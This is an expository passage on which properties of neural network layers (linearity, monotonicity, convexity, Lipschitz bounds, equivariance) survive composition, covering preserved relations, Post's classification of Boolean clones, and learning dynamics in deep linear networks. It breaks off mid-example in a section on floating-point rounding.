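# Which properties of neural network layers survive composition: linearity, monotonicity, convexity, Lipschitz bounds and equivariance

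## What does it mean for a property to survive composition?

A neural network is a composition of simpler functions, in which the output of one becomes the input of the next. These components can be single units, layers, or blocks of several layers. Designers often need a guarantee about the whole network, for example that a predicted credit score never falls when the applicant's income rises. A common way to get one is to restrict the components, but this works only for some properties. Composition *preserves* a property if the composite has it whenever every component has it.

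The alternative is to check the finished network, which is hard even for a property as simple as the one in the credit example, as *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) points out. A restriction on the components also holds throughout training, whatever the data. *Structure-Preserving Reconstruction of Convex Lipschitz Functionals on Hilbert Spaces from Finite Samples* (Kratsios, 2026) defines a class of networks that are convex for every permitted choice of weights, so no training algorithm can break the convexity.

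### A network worked by hand

A layer works in two steps. First, an affine map multiplies the input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, the bias. Then a fixed function, the activation, acts on each coordinate of the result. The usual activation is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is one coordinate of a layer, together with its weights, bias and activation. Layers with a nonlinear activation are *hidden layers*, and the last step is usually a plain affine map. With two hidden layers the whole network is

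$$F(x) = A_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(A_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3 .$$

Depth is the number of hidden layers. Some texts, including the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*, also count the output layer, which makes the depth one higher. ReLU networks compute continuous, piecewise linear functions. Another textbook chapter, *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks*, compares the graphs of these functions to origami, with flat pieces that meet along folds where some ReLU switches on or off.

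Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad N(x_1,x_2)=h_1+h_2 .$$

For the input $(3,1)$, the first unit gives 2, the second gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2)=0$, and the output is 2. For $(1,3)$, the first unit gives 0, the second gives 2, and the output is again 2. For $(2,2)$, both units and the output are 0. At most one unit is above zero for any input, and $N$ is the distance $|x_1-x_2|$. If the inputs are only 0 or 1, $N$ computes the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) also solves XOR with two ReLU units, the smallest number that suffices.

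### Five properties

| Property | Meaning | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, affine | A linear map multiplies by a matrix; an affine map also adds a constant vector | $2x_1-x_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which bends at 0 |
| Monotone | The output never decreases when any input increases | $x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ | $x_1-x_2$, which falls as $x_2$ rises |
| Convex | The value at a weighted average of two points is at most the same average of the values there | $x^2$ | $\min(x,1)$: its values at 0 and 2 average ½, but its value at 1 is 1 |
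| Lipschitz | Outputs never differ by more than $K$ times the difference of the inputs | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $K=1$ | $x^2$ on the whole line, whose slope has no limit |
| Equivariant | Transforming the input transforms the output in a matching, prescribed way | ReLU on each coordinate: swapping the inputs swaps the outputs | $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(x_1,0)$, for the same swap |

A map with several outputs is monotone or convex if each of its outputs is. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest $K$ that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and any larger number is a Lipschitz bound. Both depend on the choice of distance; Luo (2026), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, uses Euclidean distance unless stated otherwise. Equivariance is defined with respect to particular transformations of the input and the output. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode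 symmetries*, call a map invariant if the prescribed output transformation is the identity.

The network $N$ has three of the five properties. It is convex because it is a sum of two convex functions. Its Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2$, the slope of $|x_1-x_2|$ in its steepest direction, and swapping the inputs does not change the output. But $N$ is not affine, because it equals 1 at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but 0 halfway between them. It is also not monotone, because raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 while $x_2=1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0.

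### From two maps to any depth

A property $P$ survives composition if $g\circ f$, the map that sends $x$ to $g(f(x))$, has $P$ whenever $f$ and $g$ both have $P$ and $g$ accepts the outputs of $f$.

If composing two maps that have a property $P$ always gives a map with $P$, then so does composing any number of them, by induction over layers. In a network $F_n\circ\dots\circ F_1$ whose components all have $P$, the base case is $F_1$. If the composite of the first $k$ components has $P$, then composing it with $F_{k+1}$ combines two maps that have $P$, so the composite of the first $k+1$ components has $P$ too.

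*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a paper on modelling how materials respond to load, contains a short proof of this kind. Its network is monotone in the sense designers usually mean, with non-negative weights and an activation that never decreases. The network keeps its weights non-negative by using the squares of freely trained numbers. Take two inputs $x\le x'$, and suppose that every coordinate of some layer's output is at least as large for $x'$ as for $x$. Multiplying by non-negative weights, adding the same bias to both sides (even a negative one) and applying the activation all preserve this inequality, so it also holds for the next layer's output.

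The induction can also start from the output. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) uses this approach to show that input-convex networks compute convex functions, adding one earlier layer at a time in front of the part already treated. These networks have convex, non-decreasing activations and non-negative weights, except on connections that come directly from the input. The induction requires the later part of the network to be monotone as well as convex so that another layer can go in front of it. Nothing goes in front of the first layer, so weights on connections from the input can be negative. $N$ is an example, with negative weights in its first layer and positive ones after it.

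### Kept, weakened or lost

Monotonicity survives composition exactly, at any depth, because each layer preserves inequalities between its inputs. Linearity also survives exactly, because applying three linear maps in sequence is the same as applying the single matrix $A_3A_2A_1$. So does equivariance, provided that the transformation specified for each layer's output is the same as the one specified for the next layer's input.

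A Lipschitz bound survives with a number attached, and the number can grow. If $f$ has constant $K_f$ and $g$ has constant $K_g$, then

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\|\le K_g\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le K_gK_f\|x-y\| .$$

Ten layers, each with Lipschitz constant 2, give a bound of $2^{10}=1024$. The network is still Lipschitz, but a guarantee that a small change in the input changes the output at most about a thousandfold is of little use. Designers use layers with constant 1 to avoid this growth. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains energy-like functions for establishing that a controlled system is stable. Every hidden layer is 1-Lipschitz, and one chosen number $\gamma$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the entire network. The product of the layers' constants can also be larger than the network's actual constant. In $N$, the first weight matrix has constant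 2, ReLU has constant 1 and the output map has constant $\sqrt2$, so the bound is about 2.83, twice the actual constant.

*Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) proves that when a symmetry holds on only part of the input domain, exact equivariance survives stacking only on a smaller region. An input outside this region can influence an output inside it through intermediate layers, so one has to remove a strip along the boundary, and its extent depends on the paths through the layers.

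Being an AND gate does not survive composition. A unit is an AND gate if, for inputs of 0 and 1, it outputs 1 when certain inputs are 1 and certain others are 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. *Feedforward Neural Networks* builds the function "if $x$ then $y$ else $z$" from two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+z)$. The first is 1 only when $x$ and $y$ are both 1, and the second only when $x$ is 0 and $z$ is 1, so both units are AND gates, but the whole function is not.

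A network made only of AND gates also fails, so the failure doesn't depend on the OR gate at the output of that example. Let $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ detect when both inputs are 1 and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ detect when neither is, and let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1-h_2)$, which is 1 when both detectors are 0. This network computes XOR. A single AND gate can't, because one that outputs 1 at both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ cannot depend on either input, so it would output 1 everywhere.

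Convexity alone does not always survive composition either. The functions $|x|$ and $-y$ are both convex, but feeding the first into the second gives $-|x|$, which is not. Unlike the loss in the AND gate example, this one can be avoided by also requiring the maps to be non-decreasing, because composing convex, non-decreasing maps gives another map with both properties.

### Sums, skip connections, copies and products

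Besides chaining layers, most modern networks add the outputs of branches, send one vector to several blocks, and sometimes multiply two branches together. A skip connection, for example, adds a block's input to its output, giving $x+f(x)$. The induction for chains doesn't cover these operations, so each needs its own check. In the table, $K$ and $M$ are the Lipschitz constants of $f$ and $g$.

| Join | Affine | Monotone | Convex | Lipschitz | Equivariant |
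|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, $g(f(x))$ | yes | yes | only if $g$ is also non-decreasing | at most $KM$ | yes, if the transformations match where the maps meet |
| Sum, $f(x)+g(x)$ | yes | yes | yes | at most $K+M$ | yes, if both branches transform alike |
| Skip, $x+f(x)$ | yes | yes | yes | at most $1+K$ | yes, if input and output transform alike |
| Copy, $(f(x),g(x))$ | yes | yes | yes | at most $\sqrt{K^2+M^2}$ | yes, each part in its own way |
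| Product, $f(x)\,g(x)$ | no | not in general | not in general | not in general | depends on the transformation |

Adding any bias to a layer preserves monotonicity and convexity, but it can break equivariance. For example, adding $(1,0)$ to a vector breaks equivariance under swapping its coordinates. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* accordingly treats biases, activations and skip connections separately.

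For Lipschitz bounds, Luo gives a theorem that covers any network without loops whose branches join by addition. The proof is by induction over the components, ordered so that each comes after those that feed it. The bound is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the Lipschitz constants along each path. One skip block has two paths, so its bound is $1+K$. Ten such blocks in a row have $2^{10}$ paths, so even if every $f$ has constant 1, the bound is again 1024. Making every layer 1-Lipschitz therefore doesn't keep the bound at 1 when the network has skip connections.

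Products break the most of these properties. The map $x\mapsto x$ is linear, monotone, convex and 1-Lipschitz, but multiplying it by itself gives $x^2$, which is still convex but no longer linear, monotone or 1-Lipschitz. Standard attention, the part of a transformer that multiplies several vectors computed from the same input, has no global Lipschitz constant, as Luo notes. Zimmermann and Loho find that networks with multiplying units and non-negative weights are monotone only for positive inputs. They also mistakenly take such functions to be convex there. The product $x_1x_2$ is not convex, because it is close to 0 near $(2,0)$ and near $(0,2)$ but is 1 at the midpoint $(1,1)$.

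### When the network has a property its layers lack

The induction runs in one direction only. Layers with $P$ give a network with $P$, but a network can have $P$ although its layers do not, because one part can cancel what another does. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) makes the point for monotonicity: non-negative weights are sufficient, not necessary. A one-line example is the identity

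$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-y),$$

which *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses as a building block. Read as a network, the right-hand side has two nonlinear units and two weights of $-1$. The function it computes is linear and monotone.

Some examples of networks with a property that their layers lack are degenerate. Bökman and Kahl describe a network whose first layer reads only $x_1$ and whose second layer multiplies by zero. The network is invariant under swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$, although its first layer is not equivariant. Replacing that layer with zeros makes it equivariant without changing the network's function. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove a partial converse to the rule that equivariant layers make an equivariant network. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* shows that if an equivariant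 network's function determines its weights up to known symmetries and inactive units, then its layers are equivariant for some transformations of the hidden vectors. Other researchers have established that condition for activations such as tanh, but it is an open problem for ReLU.

Convexity has no such converse. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a network with two hidden layers of two units each. With $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ it computes

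$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-a+b-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b-0.5).$$

The weight $-1$ on $a$ breaks the rule for input-convex networks. But whenever the first term is positive, the second is too, and their sum is $a+2b-1.5$, in which $a$ has a positive weight. The whole function equals $\max(0,\;2a+b-0.5,\;a+2b-1.5)$, which is convex because it is a maximum of convex functions. Gagneux and colleagues prove that no input-convex network of the same size computes it.

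So a restriction on the layers can exclude functions that have the desired property. The usual way to assess how much it excludes is universal approximation. A family of networks is a universal approximator for a class of functions if it can come arbitrarily close to every function in the class. Networks with one sufficiently wide hidden layer achieve this for all continuous functions on an interval. With non-negative weights, the natural class to consider is the non-decreasing functions, and whether the networks can approximate all of them depends on the activation. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* cites a theorem that a suitable activation suffices. ReLU is not suitable because with non-negative weights it yields only convex functions, which cannot closely approximate a monotone function like $\min(x,1)$. Input-convex networks can approximate every convex function on a closed,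 bounded region. Gagneux and colleagues observe that the known construction has one unit per layer and as many layers as the function has affine pieces.

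## Why do some properties survive composition and others not?

Monotone, affine, equivariant and 1-Lipschitz functions are all defined by the relations they preserve. Whenever some inputs stand in such a relation to each other, the outputs do too. For monotone functions the relation is order, since $a\le b$ implies $f(a)\le f(b)$. Every property of this form survives composition, because the outputs of one layer stand in the relation that the next layer preserves.

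### The preserved-relation test

A relation with $m$ places is a set of lists of $m$ values. Order, for example, is the set of all pairs $(a,b)$ with $a\le b$. A function $f$ with $n$ inputs preserves a relation $R$ if, whenever we write $n$ lists from $R$ side by side as columns and apply $f$ to each row, the column of results is also in $R$. Couceiro and Lehtonen (2009) give this definition in *Galois connection for sets of operations closed under permutation, cylindrification and composition*.

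Addition preserves order, but subtraction does not. The columns $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$ are both in order, and so are their row sums, $1+2=3$ and $3+2=5$. The columns $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are also in order, but their row differences, $0-0=0$ and $0-1=-1$, are not.

Such properties survive composition. If $f$ and $g_1,\dots,g_k$ all preserve $R$, then applying $g_1,\dots,g_k$ to columns in $R$ gives $k$ new columns in $R$. Applying $f$ to those gives another column in $R$, so $f(g_1,\dots,g_k)$ preserves $R$.

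| Relation | Lists in the relation | Functions that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | $(a,b)$ with $a\le b$ | monotone |
| Weighted average, for every $t$ between 0 and 1 | $(a,b,c)$ with $c=(1-t)a+tb$ | affine |
| Graph of a transformation $T$ | $(a,b)$ with $b=T(a)$ | equivariant under $T$ |
| Distance at most $r$, for every $r>0$ | $(a,b)$ with $\lvert a-b\rvert\le r$ | 1-Lipschitz |

Linear functions also preserve the one-place relation that contains only 0. The values in a relation can be single numbers or whole vectors. Describing a swap of two coordinates, for example, requires whole vectors. For the Lipschitz condition, if the values are single numbers, the distance between two input vectors is the largest change in any coordinate, so using Euclidean distance requires whole vectors.

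The functions $g_1,\dots,g_k$ can all take the same inputs, so the proof also covers networks with branches. A skip connection, for example, adds $x$ to $f(x)$. Passing $x$ along unchanged preserves every relation, so the skip connection preserves any relation that both $f$ and addition preserve. Addition preserves order and weighted averages, but not "distance at most $r$", because if two inputs each change by $r$, their sum can change by $2r$. Skip connections therefore keep a network monotone or affine but can increase its Lipschitz bound.

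A designer can also combine properties of this form. If every component preserves both order and distance, the whole network is monotone and 1-Lipschitz.

Aten (2023), in *Discrete neural nets and polymorphic learning*, applies the test to networks with values in a finite set, and notes that the maps in equivariant networks are a case of it. In its example, the values are black-and-white images, and two images are related if they differ in at most one pixel. Rotating an image, flipping a fixed set of pixels and blanking a fixed set of pixels all preserve this relation. Adding two variable images pixel by pixel, modulo 2, does not preserve it, because changing one pixel in each can change two pixels of the sum.

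Aten's training method picks a unit at random, tries similar functions that also preserve the relation, and keeps the one with the lowest average error. The network therefore preserves the relation at every step of training. Aten reports that the error fell quickly to the lowest level the restriction allows, which was above zero, but gives no figures and does not compare the result with an unrestricted network.

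### Why convexity fails the test

The relation may change from one layer to the next. If one layer maps lists in $R_0$ to lists in $R_1$, and the next maps lists in $R_1$ to lists in $R_2$, then their composition maps lists in $R_0$ to lists in $R_2$. Layers with Lipschitz constant $K$ work this way, since they map points at most $r$ apart to points at most $Kr$ apart. So do equivariant layers whose transformation changes from one stage to the next.

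Convexity can be lost in composition because a convex function guarantees only an inequality between its outputs, while the next function's convexity guarantee applies only when its middle input is an exact average of the others. In the earlier example of $|x|$ followed by $-y$, the first function maps the inputs $-1$, $1$ and their midpoint $0$ to $1$, $1$ and $0$, so the midpoint's value is below the average of the other two. The second function maps these to $-1$, $-1$ and $0$, which puts the midpoint's value above the average, so the composition is not convex.

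Couceiro and Lehtonen describe a theory of relation pairs, due to Harnau, in which a function preserves the pair $(R,R')$ if it turns lists in $R$ into lists in $R'$. The theory requires $R'$ to be contained in $R$, so that every list of outputs is also a permitted list of inputs to the next function. Convexity does not meet this requirement. Its $R$ consists of exact averages, which are a special case of the inequality that defines $R'$, so $R$ is contained in $R'$ instead.

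No set of relations is preserved by exactly the convex functions. If one were, convexity would survive composition, and the example shows that it does not. Convexity does survive if the functions are also non-decreasing, because an inequality between their inputs then guarantees the same inequality between their outputs.

### Clones and Post's five classes

For functions of 0s and 1s, mathematicians know every property that survives composition. They classify these properties using *clones*, which are sets of functions that contain the projections (the functions that return one of their inputs) and are closed under composition. The monotone functions form a clone, and so do the 1-Lipschitz functions if distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate. A set of gates *generates* the clone of all functions one can build by wiring copies of those gates together, where the projections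 represent wires that carry an input unchanged.

Szendrei (2024) recounts in *Ivo G. Rosenberg's Work on Maximal Clones and Minimal Clones* that the logician Emil Post announced a classification of all clones of Boolean functions in 1920. Post published it in full in 1941. The classification implies that a set of gates can build every Boolean function unless all its gates lie in the same one of five classes.

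| Class | Relation that its functions preserve | A gate inside | A gate outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | $a\le b$ | AND | NOT |
| Affine | $a+b+c+d$ is even | XOR | AND |
| Self-dual | $b=\mathrm{NOT}\,a$ | majority of three | AND |
| 0-preserving | $a=0$ | XOR | NOT |
| 1-preserving | $a=1$ | AND | XOR |

*Monotone* has its usual meaning, with 0 below 1. NOT is outside the class because raising its input lowers its output.

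*Affine* here refers to arithmetic modulo 2, in which $1+1=0$. An affine gate adds some of its inputs, possibly adds 1, and outputs whether the total is odd. XOR is affine in this sense, although no affine map on the real numbers computes it. AND is not affine, because it turns the columns $(0,0,1,1)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$, which both have an even sum, into $(0,0,0,1)$, whose sum is odd.

A Boolean function is *self-dual* if flipping all its inputs flips its output. A majority vote among three inputs is self-dual, but AND is not, because it outputs 0 for both $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The self-dual functions are those that preserve the graph of NOT, so self-duality is equivariance under negation. *Clones of Borel Boolean Functions* (2024) defines the affine, self-dual and monotone functions each by one preserved relation.

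*0-preserving* gates output 0 when all their inputs are 0, and *1-preserving* gates output 1 when all their inputs are 1. XOR is 0-preserving but not 1-preserving, because it outputs 0 for $(1,1)$.

Pelletier and Martin (1990), in *Post's Functional Completeness Theorem*, state that a set of gates is complete, meaning it can build every Boolean function, if and only if, for each of the five properties, some gate in the set lacks it. Different gates can lack different properties. For example, AND and NOT form a complete set because NOT is neither monotone nor 0-preserving nor 1-preserving, and AND is neither affine nor self-dual. NAND, the negation of AND, lacks all five properties, so it is complete by itself.

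One half of the theorem follows from the preserved-relation test. If all the gates lie in one class, then so does everything built from them, and no class contains every function. The other half has to show that a set with a gate outside each class can build everything:

1. *Both constants.* A gate that is not 0-preserving outputs 1 when all its inputs are 0. Feeding the same variable $x$ into every input gives either the constant 1 or NOT. In the same way, a gate that is not 1-preserving gives either the constant 0 or NOT. If neither gives NOT, both constants are available. If one does, take a gate that is not self-dual. For some input, flipping every bit leaves its output unchanged. Feeding in $x$ where this input has a 0, and NOT $x$ where it has a 1, gives a constant, and NOT turns that constant into the other one.
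2. *NOT.* A gate that is not monotone drops from 1 to 0 when a certain input rises and the others stay fixed. Holding the others fixed with constants leaves NOT.
3. *AND.* Modulo 2, every Boolean function is a sum of products of its inputs. If a gate is not affine, one of the products contains two inputs, say $x_1$ and $x_2$. One can set the other inputs to constants so that the term $x_1x_2$ remains, which leaves $x_1x_2+\alpha x_1+\beta x_2+\gamma$. This equals $(x_1+\beta)(x_2+\alpha)$ plus a constant, so it is AND with some inputs, and perhaps the output, negated. NOT removes the negations.

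AND and NOT together build every Boolean function, by a construction given below.

There are infinitely many Boolean clones. For each $k\ge2$, take the relation that contains every list of $k$ bits except the list of all 1s. The functions that preserve it form a clone. The gate that outputs 1 when at least $k$ of its $k+1$ inputs are 1 preserves this relation for $k$ but not for $k+1$, so all these clones are different. The set of all Boolean clones is still countable because, as *Modal Fragments* (2026) notes, a finite set of gates generates each one.

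### Biases leave only seven clones

A neural network can normally compute constants. A ReLU unit whose weights are all zero outputs 1 if its bias is 1, and 0 if its bias is 0. These constants rule out three of Post's classes, because the constant 1 is not 0-preserving, the constant 0 is not 1-preserving, and neither is self-dual. They also rule out the infinite family just described, because none of its clones contains the constant 1.

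Aaronson, Grier and Schaeffer (2015), in *The Classification of Reversible Bit Operations*, a paper mainly about gates that lose no information, prove that exactly seven Boolean clones contain both constants:

| Gates, besides constants and wires | What they build |
|---|---|
| none | constants and single inputs |
| NOT | the same, and negated inputs |
| AND | conjunctions and constants |
| OR | disjunctions and constants |
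| AND and OR | all monotone functions |
| XOR and NOT | all functions that are affine modulo 2 |
| AND and NOT | all Boolean functions |

Their proof fills half a page. Because constants are available, fixing some of a gate's inputs gives another gate in the clone. Suppose first that the clone contains a gate that is not monotone. Fixing inputs then gives NOT. If the clone also contains a gate that is not affine, steps like the last one above give AND, and the clone contains everything. If all gates are affine and one depends on at least two inputs, fixing the others leaves XOR or its negation, which together with NOT generates all affine functions. If every gate depends on at most one input, NOT generates the clone. Now suppose that all gates are monotone. Either they are all constants or single inputs, or fixing inputs gives AND, OR or both.

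If units pass only 0s and 1s to each other and constants are available, restricting the units can restrict the whole network only by keeping it monotone or affine modulo 2. Narrower restrictions are special cases of these two. If the available gates include one that is not monotone and one that is not affine, possibly the same gate, networks built from them can compute any Boolean function. This result does not apply directly to ReLU networks, whose units can output values other than 0 and 1.

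Adding constants can turn a restricted network into an unrestricted one. *Model Checking for Modal Dependence Logic* (2013) gives the example of AND with XOR. Both gates are 0-preserving, so no circuit made from them computes NOT. If the constant 1 is available, $x\ \mathrm{XOR}\ 1$ is NOT $x$, and the two gates can compute every Boolean function. A designer who wants a guarantee from one of the three classes that constants rule out therefore has to restrict the biases as well as the weights.

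### AND, OR and NOT compared

AND gates alone build only conjunctions of inputs, such as $x_1\ \mathrm{AND}\ x_3$, because a conjunction of conjunctions is another conjunction. The underlying relation is $c=a\ \mathrm{AND}\ b$. A function preserves this relation if its output on the place-by-place AND of any two inputs equals the AND of its outputs on those inputs. Only conjunctions and constants do this. OR does not, because it outputs 1 on both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but 0 on their place-by-place AND, $(0,0)$.

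AND and OR can build every monotone function that preserves 0 and 1, which is every monotone function except the two constants. Each such function is an OR of conjunctions, one for each input on which the function is 1, and each conjunction is the AND of the variables that are 1 in that input. The OR is 1 on all of these inputs. It is 0 on every other input, because if a conjunction were 1 there, that input would have 1s everywhere that some input with output 1 has them, and monotonicity would make the function 1 there too.

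AND and NOT are enough to build any Boolean function. They give OR, because $x\ \mathrm{OR}\ y$ is the negation of $(\mathrm{NOT}\,x)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (\mathrm{NOT}\,y)$. The construction for monotone functions then works for any function if each conjunction also includes the negations of the variables that are 0. The constant 0 leaves no conjunctions to join, but it can be written as $x\ \mathrm{AND}\ (\mathrm{NOT}\,x)$.

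The number of functions that each set of gates can build shows how much the choice matters:

| Gates | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| AND, OR | 4 | 18 | 166 |
| AND, NOT | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

This also explains how the network of AND gates computed XOR. Those gates could require some inputs to be 0, so they were ANDs with NOTs attached, and networks of such gates can compute every Boolean function. A composition of AND gates is guaranteed to be a conjunction only if the gates don't negate their inputs.

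The classification covers only which functions a set of gates can build, regardless of how many gates they need. Some functions in a clone need circuits of exponential size.

### Do relations account for every surviving property?

Any property that passes the preserved-relation test survives composition. On a finite set of values, the converse also holds, provided that "survives" means that projections have the property and composition with branches preserves it. The functions with such a property form a set called a clone. Geiger (1968), in *Closed systems of functions and predicates*, and Bodnarchuk and colleagues independently proved that every clone on a finite set consists of all the functions that preserve some set of relations.

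The proof constructs the relation from the clone itself. The AND clone contains three functions of two inputs. Listing their outputs for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 gives three columns:

$$x_1:\ 0011,\qquad x_2:\ 0101,\qquad x_1\ \mathrm{AND}\ x_2:\ 0001 .$$

These three columns form a four-place relation. Every function in the clone preserves it, because applying one to columns of outputs gives the outputs of a composite, which is also in the clone. OR does not preserve it, because applying OR to the columns for $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives OR's own column, $0111$, which is not one of the three. For any clone on a finite set and any function outside it, the same construction gives a relation that the clone preserves and the function does not.

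The theorem guarantees that a relation exists, but not that it is simple. For functions of $n$ Boolean inputs, this construction produces a relation with $2^n$ places.

On infinite sets, such as the real numbers, relations with finitely many places are no longer enough to define every property that survives composition. Continuity survives composition, and Goldstern and Pinsker's *A survey of clones on infinite sets* lists the continuous functions as an example of a clone. But no set of such relations defines continuity. If a function fails to preserve one of these relations, finitely many inputs are enough to show it. Some continuous function agrees with the original function on those inputs, so it fails to preserve the relation too. So if all continuous functions preserve such a relation, all functions do.

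The same argument applies to being Lipschitz with some unspecified constant. But the distance relations in the table above do define being 1-Lipschitz. Goldstern and Pinsker explain that relations with finitely many places define exactly the *locally closed* clones. A clone is locally closed if it contains every function that, on each finite set of inputs, agrees with some member of the clone. Relations with infinitely many places can define the other clones. For example, the relation between a convergent sequence and its limit can define continuity.

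### More than two values

Post's complete list has no counterpart for larger sets of values. Szendrei cites a theorem of Yanov and Muchnik that a set of three values already has as many clones as there are real numbers.

The test for whether a set of functions can build every other function extends to any finite set of values. It requires checking only the *maximal* clones, which are contained in no larger clone except the set of all functions. There are five for two values, which are Post's classes, and 18 for three values. Ivo Rosenberg described the maximal clones for every finite set in a theorem announced in 1965. Each one consists of all the functions that preserve a particular relation, and these relations fall into six types.

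Several of these types correspond to familiar properties. Monotone functions preserve orders with a least and a greatest element, equivariant functions preserve graphs of certain permutations, and affine functions preserve the affine relation $a-b+c=d$. Another type, the central relations, covers some cases of the distance relation. On the values 0, 1 and 2, "differ by at most 1" is central because 1 differs by at most 1 from every value. Rosenberg's list also contains equivalence relations, which divide the values into groups. A function preserves an equivalence relation if replacing any inputs with others from the same groups leaves the output in the same group.

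Real-valued networks are harder to classify than networks with finitely many values. Goldstern and Pinsker report that an infinite set $X$ of size $|X|$ has $2^{2^{|X|}}$ clones and just as many maximal ones, and they see no hope of a complete description. Computers store numbers with finitely many bits, so Rosenberg's theorem applies in principle to the networks they run, but there are still too many clones to list. For real-valued networks, one has to test each property separately, by finding either a relation that every component preserves or two components that have the property but whose composite lacks it.

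## What can a network of linear layers compute, and what does one nonlinearity change?

A network made only of linear layers computes a linear map, and a single layer can compute the same one. Take two layers with the matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first layer turns the input $(1,1)$ into $(3,1)$, and the second turns that into $(3,10)$. Multiplying $(1,1)$ by the product $A_2A_1$ gives $(3,10)$ in one step. Biases don't change this, because

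$$A_2(A_1x+b_1)+b_2=A_2A_1x+(A_2b_1+b_2),$$

which is a single affine layer. With $b_1=(1,0)$ and $b_2=(0,-1)$, for example, its bias is $(1,2)$.

Adding linear layers can even shrink the set of functions a network can compute. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can vary. A layer with $k$ units passes on only $k$ numbers, so the rank of the whole product is at most the width of the narrowest layer. For example, if two inputs pass through a single unit that computes $x_1+x_2$, no later layer can recover $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately. This limit on rank is the only restriction, because any matrix whose rank is at most the narrowest width is the product of some choice of layers.

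### Depth still changes training

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how deep linear networks learn. In the simplest case, the network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and training should bring the product $ab$ to a target $s$. Gradient descent on the error $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$ changes the weights at the rates

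$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

If both weights start equal and small, their product $u=ab$ follows $du/dt=2u(s-u)$. It grows slowly near 0, quickly in the middle and slowly again near $s$, so the error plateaus for a long time and then drops suddenly. Starting from $u=0.001$, the product reaches half the target after about 1.0 units of time if $s=4$, and after about 3.5 if $s=1$. A network with a single weight $w$ follows $dw/dt=s-w$. Its error has no plateau, and starting from 0, $w$ reaches half the target after about 0.7 units for any $s$.

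For networks with many inputs and outputs, Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with its own strength $s$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the patterns, each pattern follows the equation above, and the network learns the strongest patterns first. If the hidden layer has only $k$ units, the network learns only the $k$ strongest patterns. Simulations from small random weights gave similar curves, as did a tanh network on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that the tanh result probably depends on the problem.

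Saxe and colleagues also trained linear networks with between 2 and 99 weight matrices on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With the best learning rate for each depth, training time levelled off as depth increased. These networks started from specially aligned weights. A later version of the paper showed that starting from random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, gives the same independence from depth.

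Researchers still use deep linear networks as a model of training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes training from small weights as a series of stops at saddle points, where the error is flat but not at a minimum. Each escape raises the rank of the network's matrix by one. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) explains that other starting weights lead to "lazy" learning, in which the network starts closer to a minimum than to a saddle point. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) applies the theory to spectral gradient descent, a method related to the Muon optimizer. This method learns faster than ordinary gradient descent but no longer tends to find simple, low-rank solutions first.

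### A linear network that computed a nonlinear function

A stack of linear layers is guaranteed to equal a single linear layer only in exact arithmetic, and computers round their results. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), by Jakob Foerster, describes an experiment that uses this rounding to make a deep linear network compute nonlinear functions.

In the 32-bit floating-point format, the smallest positive number with full precision is $m=2^{-126}$, or about $10^{-38}$. The format has a special representation for smaller numbers, but TensorFlow, the software in the experiment, replaced them with zero in every operation except matrix multiplication. The order of addition can then change the result. Take the numbers $2.5m$, $-1.6m$ and $m$, whose exact sum is $1.9m$. Adding the first two gives $0.9m$, which becomes 0, so the total is $m$. Adding the last two first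 gives $-0.6m$, which also becomes 0, so the total is $2.5m$.

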